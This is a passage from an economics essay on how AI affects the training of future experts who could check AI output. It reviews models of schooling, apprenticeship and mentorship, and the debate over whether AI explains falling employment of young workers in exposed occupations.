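Recent test results are another reason not to treat years of education as a measure of skill. The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. On average, nearly one adult in five had only the lowest levels of proficiency in all three areas tested: literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Over the previous decade, average literacy had clearly improved only in Finland and Denmark, although younger and better-educated people had been replacing older ones in the workforce almost everywhere. The survey uses everyday tasks, so it doesn't measure how many people could audit a model or review a contract, but it does show that skills in the population from which supervisors would be drawn have not been rising on their own.

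### Where the framework needs amending

The race model fits most of the twentieth century well, though its developers acknowledge exceptions. Autor and colleagues found that growth in demand for college workers slowed from the early 1990s, as computers and robots were spreading. They call this puzzling and suggest that a model with only two kinds of worker may not capture the effects of those machines. Unions and minimum wages also affect pay, and may explain some of the changes attributed to technology in the model.

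Rising returns to education accounted for 75 percent of the increase in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent of the increase from 2000 to 2017. Most of the later increase occurred among people with the same level of education, chiefly college graduates, so being a graduate was already a poor guide to what employers were paying for before AI could write. Returns rose most for advanced training. A year of graduate or professional school was associated with about 7 percent higher hourly pay in 1980 and about 19 percent in 2017, while the return to a year of school before college hardly changed.

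Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, revisits the subject with newer data. Wage inequality has narrowed modestly in the past decade but remains historically high. Extending the period to 2023 lowers education's share of the increase in inequality since 2000 to 33 percent, and since the pandemic the college premium has not followed the path the model predicts. Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons but does not choose among them.

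He also suggests considering which expertise each technology destroys and which it requires. Factories made artisans' skills less valuable and created demand for "mass expertise", the reading, arithmetic and clerical skills of a high school graduate. Computers then took over much routine clerical and production work, and demand moved to "elite expertise", expert knowledge applied to high-stakes decisions. Older software could only follow steps a programmer had spelled out, so know-how that nobody could write down kept its value. Machine learning systems learn tasks from examples, so they can do work for which no instructions exist. Katz leaves open which expertise this will erode and which it will make more valuable.

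Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, had already explained why the original race model cannot answer that. It treats a worker's skills and the tasks of the job as the same thing. A lawyer uses legal skills for several tasks, including drafting and checking contracts. If AI takes over drafting, a law firm may want the same person to do less drafting and more checking. In the race model, demand for lawyers can only go up or down. A task-based model can represent the change, and Acemoglu and Autor argue that this approach gives education an even larger role in economic growth than the original did.

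### How far the history applies to AI

Even an amended model would be a model of wages, and wages do not measure the ability to check work. If the relative supply of graduates doubled while demand stayed the same, then with σ at 1.6 the college premium would fall from 96 percent to about 27 percent, even though graduates would be no worse at finding errors. A profession can also be well paid because it restricts entry. The history of the college premium is therefore evidence of how much employers wanted educated people and how many they could get, but not of how many of those people would notice an AI system's mistake.

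Earlier expansions of schooling also taught people to do things the new machines could not. An office that bought typewriters needed typists, and a chemical works needed people who could read a formula. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) observes that AI can produce research, writing and analysis that used to require a well-educated person, so it might reduce the demand for schooling, whereas earlier technologies raised it. The article describes an experiment in which educated and less-educated people did an exercise resembling a workplace problem. The educated group did much better without AI, and its lead shrank substantially when both groups had it. An employer who just wants the exercise done therefore has less reason to value education. But a supervisor has to notice when the AI's answer is wrong, and the smaller gap in finished work does not show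 whether the two groups were equally likely to do so. The article leaves open whether AI will reduce the demand for schooling, since educated workers may turn out to make the best use of it.

Changes in schools also take decades to reach the whole workforce. If people work for about forty years, a fortieth of the workforce is replaced each year, so even a perfect course that began producing graduates tomorrow would reach a quarter of workers after ten years. Change in the United States was no quicker. Goldin gives the average schooling of the male labour force as 7.72 years in 1920 and 10.86 in 1970, a gain of about three years in half a century that included the entire high school movement. Schools could not match the pace of AI progress METR has measured, even if that pace slowed considerably, which strengthens Rayo's case for teaching general principles.

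The high school movement also had the advantage that pupils and their parents could see what they would gain. A farmer's son in 1915 knew what a clerk earned. If AI lowers graduates' pay in general, fewer people will choose long and expensive training, even if society needs more highly trained people to check AI's work. If the rewards go to work that is hard to measure, as Catalini and colleagues expect, a school-leaver can't easily tell which work that will be.

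Governments could choose the courses and pay for them, as Congress did in 1958, but they might choose badly. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models an education planner who teaches more of a skill because AI makes it much easier to teach, but overlooks that AI is also making the skill less valuable at work. This could happen with programming. With an AI tutor, pupils might learn to write simple programs in half the time, and a ministry that judged courses by classroom results would expand programming classes. The pupils would then look for work in a market where AI writes simple programs for almost nothing, and they would have spent little time on the harder skill of finding faults in programs they did not write.

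## Whether expertise comes from schooling or from work

Mass education taught millions of people to read plans, keep accounts and solve equations, and most of them learned the rest of their trade at work. If AI takes over that work, more schooling will replace it only to the extent that schools can provide what the work provided. Few studies measure this directly, so economists have relied on models, and three recent ones differ on what a beginner gets from a job. Catalini and colleagues treat the job as practice. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, treat it as what the beginner gives in exchange for training. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, treats it as a way to gain access to a good mentor.

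### Schooling multiplied by practice

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, expertise is a stock that people build up by learning and lose through disuse. If S is the stock, it changes over time like this:

change in S = δ · Te^γ · (Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ) − d·S

Te is time spent learning theory, Tm is time spent on routine work, and Tsim is time spent practising mainly to learn, as in a mock trial. The fidelity σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. δ sets how fast learning turns into expertise, and d is the share of expertise that fades each year. Most of the argument depends on γ, the weight of theory relative to practice, which is also between 0 and 1. Catalini and colleagues would expect a high γ in theoretical physics and a low one in entrepreneurship.

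The formula multiplies theory by practice, so each adds more when a person has more of the other, and theory adds nothing without practice. A trainee who knows contract law learns more from watching a negotiation, and one who has sat through negotiations better understands what the law is for.

Te covers only part of what schools provide. Catalini and colleagues count the original research for a doctoral dissertation as practice and the coursework before it as theory. By the same reasoning, a medical student's months on the wards would also count as practice. A low γ would therefore count against lectures, but not necessarily against schools.

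Expertise settles at the level where learning just replaces what fades. Setting the change in S to zero gives:

S = (δ/d) · Te^γ · (Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ)

Suppose AI leaves beginners a tenth of their former practice and nobody provides simulations. If γ is 0.4, expertise falls to 0.1^0.6, or about 25 percent of its old level. Restoring it through theory alone would require multiplying the time spent on theory by 10^(0.6/0.4), or about 32. If γ is 0.7, expertise falls to about 50 percent, and 2.7 times as much theory would restore it. Simulation helps more when γ is low. With γ at 0.4, simulations of fidelity 0.5 that filled 60 percent of the old practice time would add 0.3 to the remaining 0.1, raising expertise to 0.4^0.6, or about 58 percent.

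Nobody has time to study 32 times as much as before, so the model makes time spent on theory, routine work, simulation and judgement add up to a fixed total. In a hypothetical career, a person spent 20 percent of their time on theory, 50 percent on routine work and 30 percent on judging and directing. AI cuts the routine work to 5 percent, which frees 45 percent of their time. The table shows expertise as a share of its old level for different uses of the freed time.

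| Use of the freed time | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25% | 50% |
| All theory | 40% | 114% |
| All simulation, at fidelity 0.5 | 70% | 84% |

With these shares of time, longer courses could fully make up for the lost work only if γ is at least about 0.66. They could more than make up for it if γ is 0.7, but would leave people with less than half of the old expertise if it is 0.4.

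These inputs are all illustrative. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate γ and say only that it is "significantly less than 1" for many high-stakes tasks, which is true of the values in both columns. The closest thing to an estimate is a disputed rule of thumb from corporate training, described in Hardman's *From Designing Courses to Designing Work*. It holds that 70 percent of workplace learning comes from doing the job, 20 percent from other people and 10 percent from formal training. The rule can't serve as an estimate of γ, because it concerns people who have already left school and because a γ of 0.1 would mean that making up for a 90 percent loss of practice takes a billion times as much theory.

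In the formula, γ is the percentage by which expertise eventually rises when time spent on theory rises by 1 percent. Estimating it properly would require testing how well people with different amounts of theory and practice perform unaided. γ would probably differ between occupations, and perhaps between kinds of error within one occupation. An auditor might learn to spot a misapplied accounting rule mostly from books, but learn to spot a client who is hiding something mostly from meeting clients.

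### The Missing Junior Loop

In the Missing Junior Loop, an employer that automates juniors' work saves money immediately, but the loss of expertise takes years to show, and the managers who made the cut may have changed jobs by then. If expertise fades by 10 percent a year and γ is 0.4, cutting practice by 90 percent reduces expertise to about 71 percent of its old level after five years, 53 percent after ten, and eventually 25 percent.

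As expertise falls, checking gets more expensive. Catalini and colleagues set the cost of checking a task equal to the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the checker's expertise. If wages and the checking budget stay fixed, the longest delay a firm can afford shrinks in proportion to expertise. If expertise fell to 25 percent of its old level, a firm that could once check work whose faults take a year to appear could only check work whose faults appear within three months. It could still catch an error in the monthly payroll, but it would have to accept a new pension scheme unchecked because the faults would take too long to appear.

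Catalini and colleagues also write that a beginner working beside an expert sees the answer, which few facts the expert looked at, and how much the expert ignored. They think people need this to judge AI output, because it gives them a sense of where things tend to go wrong.

However, the formula does not include time spent directing and verifying AI as a source of expertise. If an hour of checking taught a third as much as an hour of doing the work, and juniors spent all their lost practice time checking, effective practice would fall by 60 percent rather than 90. With γ at 0.4, expertise would then settle at 58 percent instead of 25.

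Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, gives a reason to think that checking work teaches less than doing it. A reviewer works on material that someone or something else has already organised. A lawyer who does her own research follows citations from case to case and gradually builds what Cline calls a "doctrinal geography", a mental map of how the cases relate to one another. She learns where courts disagree and which arguments a particular judge will like. Someone who only reads the finished memo might confirm that every case in it exists without noticing that the most important one is missing. Cline's argument is about how lawyers learn and doesn't supply a number for the formula.

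Routine work may also have taught less than the formula assumes. Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* describes juniors who learned by revising copies of old files, with the amount of feedback depending on who had time. The formula counts an hour like that the same as an hour with an attentive partner. It also caps σ at 1, so a simulated hour can never teach more than a real one, although Catalini and colleagues write elsewhere that AI simulations could be far more efficient than ordinary on-the-job training. If σ were 2 in the earlier example, simulation filling 60 percent of the old practice time would raise expertise to about 117 percent of its old level.

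The biggest gap is between the formula and the proofs. To prove that automation erodes expertise, Catalini and colleagues switch to a simpler law that adds routine work to simulated practice and counts schooling as simulated practice, so an hour of learning off the job fully replaces an hour of work. The proof therefore shows that expertise falls if people spend less time learning overall, but not that schooling can't make up for lost work. That claim depends on the multiplication in the original formula and on the unknown γ.

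In their account, even excellent simulation can bring people only up to what experts already know, because AI can also learn any task that someone can simulate perfectly. This might be less of a problem for supervision than it sounds, since much of the checking requires only what good experts know today.

### The Codifier's Curse

Unlike the Missing Junior Loop, which concerns people who never become experts, the Codifier's Curse concerns existing experts, whose knowledge becomes data for AI. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the knowledge available to AI grows through research and through β·Tnm, where Tnm is the time experts spend directing and checking AI, and β is the share of what they do that software records. For example, a lawyer's correction to an AI-drafted lease adds to this knowledge, so by next year the AI may routinely handle the kind of unusual case that needs her now.

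An expert will keep supplying corrections as long as they pay her more today than she expects to lose in future earnings. Suppose a lawyer earns $300 for an hour of corrections, and that hour reduces the combined future earnings of the 1,000 lawyers in her field by $500. Her share of the loss is 50 cents, so she accepts. But if all 1,000 do the same, each gains $300 and loses $500. They would be better off if they all refused, but any one of them could then earn $300 by accepting.

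The two problems reinforce each other, because corrections that extend what AI can do leave juniors with even less routine work. The strength of this effect depends on β, which Catalini and colleagues do not estimate, and they leave the curse out of their core model to keep the mathematics manageable. The same records could also help supervisors, since logs of unusual cases and past failures make checking easier, as Catalini and colleagues point out. A law firm could also use its file of corrected leases to teach trainees where AI drafts go wrong. Experts' corrections could therefore reduce or increase the supply of supervisors, perhaps depending on who gets to study them.

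Catalini and colleagues call the shift of rewards towards hard-to-measure work "measurability-biased" change, in contrast to the race model's skill-biased change. A junior analyst's market research is easy to measure and gets feedback almost immediately, while an investor who backs a new company may wait a decade to find out whether she was right. Pay for measurable work falls towards the cost of the computing that does it, no matter how many years of study the work used to require.

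This would change both what schools should teach and how much. A course with a clear answer key is easy to mark, but AI can also be trained on that key. High pay for unmeasured work isn't secure either, because someone may find a way to measure it. As experts become more expensive, so does checking, which gives firms another reason to skip it. So rising pay for good judges of AI output wouldn't prove that society employs enough of them.

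### Training paid for with routine work

In Garicano and Rayo's work, beginners may be able to learn quickly, but the difficulty is paying for their training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills an employee can take to a competitor. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that law firms got round this because they could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered her salary and gave the firm a return while she learned.

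Their AI model builds on an earlier one in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), which assumes that a novice has no money, can leave at any time with whatever he has learned, and can't make a binding promise to pay later. In the model, the expert could teach him everything instantly and at no cost, but he would then leave, so she passes on her knowledge gradually and takes what he produces in the meantime. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that a novice who could learn it all in one or two years might spend ten years doing so.

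Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, found that the expert earns most by first teaching the novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e of full output, or about 37 percent. The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms and turns up wherever something grows at a steady compound rate. A simplified version with continuous training shows why it appears here:

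1. Let a fully trained person produce 1 unit a year, let r be the interest rate and let the apprenticeship last T years. The novice hands over everything he produces until T and keeps everything afterwards.
2. He stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. Since the reward is T years away at the start, the expert can't safely teach him more than enough to produce e^(−rT).
3. As the reward gets closer, she can teach him more, and his output grows at rate r. Discounting cancels this growth, so each year of his work is worth the same to her when seen from the start.
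4. Her total return is therefore T·e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives her more years of work but means starting with a less capable novice. The best length is T = 1/r, which makes his starting output 1/e.

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the apprenticeship lasts ten years.

AI sets a minimum on how much a firm must teach a novice before he can start repaying it for his training, because his work adds no value if AI can do everything he can. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Garicano's lecture *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) instead uses the value of AI working alone as the denominator.

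If the ratio is above e, AI's level is less than 1/e of full output. The firm would have brought the novice past that level anyway, so training takes as long as before. Training is also at least as profitable as before, because a fully trained person is at least as productive with AI as without it. So e is the threshold above which careers are guaranteed to remain viable.

At a hypothetical law firm, a fully trained associate used to produce work worth $500,000 a year and, with AI, produces $750,000. This example ignores salaries and overheads and keeps the interest rate at 10 percent. Before AI, training an associate was worth about $1.8 million to the partners. If AI alone can produce work worth $250,000 a year, the ratio of the trained associate's output with AI to AI's output alone is 3. The firm then starts a new associate at an output of about $276,000 a year, just above AI's level,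 trains her for ten years and gains about $2.8 million.

Now suppose AI alone can produce $500,000, which makes the ratio 1.5. The firm has to give away two-thirds of what it could teach before the associate is useful to it, and she learns the rest in about four years. Training her is still worth about $2.0 million, slightly more than before AI. So a ratio below e removes the guarantee, but training may continue. If AI reaches $700,000, the ratio falls to 1.07, the apprenticeship lasts about eight months and the firm gains a little under $500,000. If recruiting the associate and bringing her up to AI's level costs more than that, the firm will stop hiring. Garicano likewise warns in his slides of collapse below the threshold, especially where bringing in new people is expensive.

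Assuming that teaching is instant simplifies the math but removes the problem that worries Catalini and colleagues. If knowledge can be passed on at any speed, a shorter apprenticeship reduces only the partners' profit, and an associate who finishes in eight months is as good as one who took ten years. *Working to Learn*, by Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, drops this assumption. In their model, the novice first learns as fast as possible on a constant wage, and the employer later slows the training to get more work out of him. They compare this with doctoral students, who get much of their training in the first years and then work as research and teaching assistants.

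If expertise comes from work, AI is more of a threat to training. Trainees then need years to reach AI's level, and until they do, the firm can sell little of their work. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) warns that law firms that don't invent a new kind of apprenticeship risk having lawyers who supervise AI without the judgement to know when it is wrong.

Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, ran an experiment that separated two reasons a firm might respond to AI by training fewer people. The firm may expect to need fewer specialists, or it may still need them but no longer want to train them. The second reason, which matches Garicano and Rayo's worry, explained less than a third of the average cut in training. It explained substantially more where AI automated a large share of the tasks, so it could matter more as AI improves.

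Older AI did not have this effect. *AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (2024) used survey data from German firms for 2019 to 2021 and found that firms that adopted AI took on more apprentices but gave existing staff less further training. The data come from before ChatGPT, when AI could probably do little of a beginner's office work, but they show that AI use and apprenticeships can grow together.

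### Who learns from whom

A country could keep all its entry-level jobs and still produce worse experts. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts differ in skill, and the skill is tacit, so a novice can learn it only by working with an expert. Each novice ends the first period with exactly his mentor's skill. Novices will accept low pay to work with the best experts, but pay can't fall below zero, because novices have no savings and no bank will lend against skill that it can neither verify nor repossess. The best experts therefore have far more applicants than places. Ide compares this with leading professional firms, where juniors put up with very long hours for their pay.

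In a hypothetical city with 60 experienced lawyers and 60 novices, each practising lawyer runs two cases at a time and needs three novices on each, so the ten best lawyers employ all 60 novices. AI then takes over a third of the routine work, and each case needs only two novices. The ten best lawyers now employ only 40 novices. The other 20 find work with the lawyers ranked eleventh to fifteenth, who couldn't afford novices before. All 60 still have jobs, and the city handles 30 cases instead of 20. But a third of the next generation will have learned from someone outside the top ten, and they will teach the generation after that.

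Over time this slows growth. Suppose skill follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, a common way of describing a population in which a few people are far better than the rest. If each practising lawyer trains n novices, skill at every rank grows by a factor of n^(1/3) per generation. With 30-year generations, growth is about 2.0 percent a year when n is six and about 1.6 percent when n is four. These numbers are only an example, but Ide proves more generally that better automation of entry-level work raises output at once and can lower later growth, even if no novice loses a job.

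Automation can also speed up learning. If AI reduces the time a lawyer spends supervising each case, she can run more cases. With two novices per case, she again needs six novices if she runs three cases, and ten if she runs five. With ten novices each, the six best lawyers train all 60, and growth in the same example rises to about 2.6 percent a year. AI that creates new tasks for novices has a similar effect, because the best experts hire more novices.

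Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like the harmful case. This may be because current automation saves senior people too little time, or because supervisors have reached the limit of their attention. The second reason seems more likely to last. If a senior lawyer has to read everything an agent produces in a long task, she may not be able to take on more cases or novices.

He also says that there is little direct evidence of novices moving between mentors because of technology. There are anecdotes about graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them, and studies of recessions show that a worse first job can affect earnings and skill for years. Those studies support the idea that first placements matter, but placements matter even more in the model, because a novice can never outgrow his mentor or learn from a second one. The basic version also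 assumes that any routine task gives a novice full access to what the mentor knows. That may be unrealistic, since someone could spend two years formatting an expert's documents and learn little of the expert's skill.

Working near an expert may not be enough either. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment by Ju and Aral in which people paired with AI sent 18 percent fewer social and emotional messages than people in all-human teams. A junior lawyer who asks the AI first could work for an excellent lawyer and seldom speak to her.

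AI might spread good practice among workers. Garicano describes a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant passed on the best agents' methods, and novices' productivity rose by 34 percent. If people learn tacit skills this way, a mediocre mentor does less damage than Ide's model implies. But higher productivity while using the assistant does not show that the novices learned the skills.

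### What schools could do

If Catalini and colleagues are right about practice, a university should focus more on how students spend their time than on how long its courses are. If γ is low, a law school would do better to replace some lectures with drafting, mock trials and supervised work for real clients than to add a year of lectures. If γ is high, it could keep most of its curriculum and teach for longer. Moving towards practice seems safer while γ is unknown, because half-fidelity simulation recovers most of the old expertise in both columns of the table, while extra theory fails badly in one.

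Rayo's target is for universities to produce graduates who can already do more than AI does alone. In Garicano and Rayo's model, meeting this target helps a law firm only if teaching beginners takes time and money, as it does in reality. In the simplified version of the model, the firm can teach a beginner up to AI's level without spending either, so it gains nothing when a university does it instead. In the example with a ratio of 1.07, the firm would find it worthwhile to hire again if a university took over most of a $500,000 starting cost.

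In his Silicon Continent essay, Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", below which people compete with AI and above which they can direct it. He expects this threshold to rise. He wants universities to teach students how to diagnose faults in AI models, along with causal inference, version control (keeping track of changes to code) and detailed knowledge of an industry. A graduate who barely clears the threshold may be below it a year later, so a university would have to aim well above it, or teach things that also raise the limit on how skilled graduates can become.

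Student finance might also help, since novices in the model are stuck because they can't pay cash for training. Many governments already lend students money for university fees. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo mentions grants and loans for apprenticeships, and contracts under which trainees would work for lower pay after they finish, though he notes that these options are costly for the trainee or for society. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement.

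Ide's basic model does not include schools, and all novices in it start out the same. Better schooling might still help if it let each of the best experts train more novices, for instance because graduates needed less supervision. A government could also pay those experts directly to take more trainees, as novices would themselves if they could borrow. Subsidizing every entry-level job would work less well, because much of the money would go to firms with little to teach.

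Past retraining results give some support to learning at work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examined the main American federal programme for workers, using earlier computerisation as a test case. Employer-led training, notably apprenticeships, was most strongly associated with success. But the programme rarely moved people into more skilled work, many returned to their old field, and some of the wage gains may have been a recovery from a bad year. Employers also choose their apprentices, so the better results may partly reflect whom they chose.

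The models also differ in what would reveal a problem. A fall in the hiring of beginners, which payroll records can show, would fit both Catalini and colleagues' account and Garicano and Rayo's. If Ide is right, hiring could hold steady while training got worse, so an economist would need to know which firms the beginners joined and who supervised them.

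## Whether AI is removing beginners' jobs

If employers are hiring fewer beginners because AI does their work, the number of young workers should be falling in the occupations where AI can do the most work, while their older colleagues keep their jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports this pattern in American payroll records. The paper was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later with data to June 2026. Economists mostly accept that young people's employment in these occupations has fallen behind, but they disagree about how far and whether AI is the reason.

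### The payroll records

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of those firms from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the other end. They measure changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

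By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had 89 by June 2026. That is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the less exposed occupations. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15 percent. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in five exposed jobs has disappeared.

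In the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell among young workers, and by at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Most beginners who already had jobs therefore seem to have kept them, and the people who lost out were those who would have been hired after them.

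How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to its Claude models or work on them with Claude. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation (roughly the typical spread between occupations) more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with little difference for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such pattern for collaborative use, and consider this contrast their most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the decline.

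### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge but complements tacit knowledge. They scored each occupation's reliance on codified knowledge by how much formal education and knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and law it requires. They scored its reliance on tacit knowledge by how much work experience and on-the-job training it requires, and how much it involves activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

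Wage data give some support to the second finding. According to Fortune (2026), J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the pay advantage of experienced workers has been rising in AI-exposed occupations.

There is better evidence that experience protects people's jobs than that book learning puts them at risk. The codified score is largely a measure of education, and its link with young people's employment is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link for the tacit score holds after the same adjustment. Neither score measures whether someone can find mistakes in an AI system's work. But if supervisors need tacit knowledge, as Catalini and colleagues argue, employers are keeping the people who have it and hiring fewer who might acquire it.

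### How large the gap really is

Adjusting for education also weakens the main result. Without adjustments, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which could easily be due to chance.

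It is hard to say which figure is right. If AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for college removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates had a bad few years for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the adjustment is needed. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 percent. However, among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

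The two groups of occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain. But that reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a simple return to normal does not explain the fall since then.

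ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than American employers overall. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but most of it comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. It would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole economy, but the evidence is most consistent in the industries where many future checkers of contracts, accounts and software start.

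Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all this. In a summary published with the revision, they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method, and that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

### Evidence from other records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's records of employers and their workers. The records don't give occupations, so the paper compares industries within each state and can't show whether a bank, for example, cut back on junior analysts or on tellers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured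 relative to the number of young employees, which had fallen. A firm that once had 100 young employees and hired 30 a year has about the same hiring rate if it now has 88 and hires 26.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, finds a smaller change in the Current Population Survey, a household survey covering around 100,000 people. Among those aged 20 to 24, the share of employment in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Fewer young people were entering these jobs directly from outside the workforce, as new graduates do, while layoffs had not increased. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points even if everyone affected had become unemployed.

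All three studies infer AI's influence from the kind of work people do, without knowing whether their employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examined the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and treated a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. It found that junior employment declined sharply after adoption. ProMarket describes similar results from Sweden, where employers with high AI exposure hired fewer 22- to 25-year-olds. Separations there changed only about a quarter as much as hiring did, but Swedish law restricts dismissals, which would push firms towards cutting recruitment anyway.

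These results are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer juniors may be the most likely to advertise for an AI specialist. Other studies of adopters have been more reassuring. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites one in which employment at American adopters grew by 10 percent within two years. That is compatible with the résumé evidence, since a firm can grow while hiring fewer beginners. A Danish study conflicts with that evidence more directly. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, it found that early-career employment had fallen in Denmark too, but not because of AI adoption.

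### Interest rates or AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet use job advertisements to argue that the fall in hiring was due to interest rates. In more than 238 million American postings, they found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve had just begun its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years, and ChatGPT was not released until more than six months later. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies, and they think employers could not have reacted to AI so quickly.

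They also have an explanation for why only the young seem to suffer. In a profession with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The older groups would stay the same size, because each would gain as many people from the group below as it lost. A hiring freeze that had nothing to do with age would therefore look like a problem for beginners. In line with this, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

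Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to interest rates, they found that occupations exposed to AI react less than average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations had fallen behind whether or not the occupation was sensitive to rates. However, the estimates are not specific to young workers, come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss the effect of the 2022 interest rate rises on office work.

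In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, and that the earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other causes. In the August revision, they also responded to the point about ageing. They found that the rate at which workers aged out of the youngest group had not changed much, and that the same gap appeared in jobs that need no degree, where people start younger.

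Tucker found that industries exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates, and that such changes might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. Tucker also found signs of a sudden drop in hiring when ChatGPT appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the slow corporate adoption that Iscenko and Curto Millet describe.

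The interest-rate explanation is strongest for 2022 and 2023. Rates stopped rising and then fell, but the gap kept widening. AI has also become far more capable since 2023. SIEPR's review also describes AI as a more plausible cause from 2024 onwards than before.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the loss of beginners' jobs. Beginners learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so a firm whose staff work remotely has less reason to hire them. Many jobs exposed to AI are also jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records, and the link remained. If Lambert and Schindler are right, a government that wanted more trainees would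 do better to get experts and beginners working together in person than to restrict AI.

### The graduates of 2026

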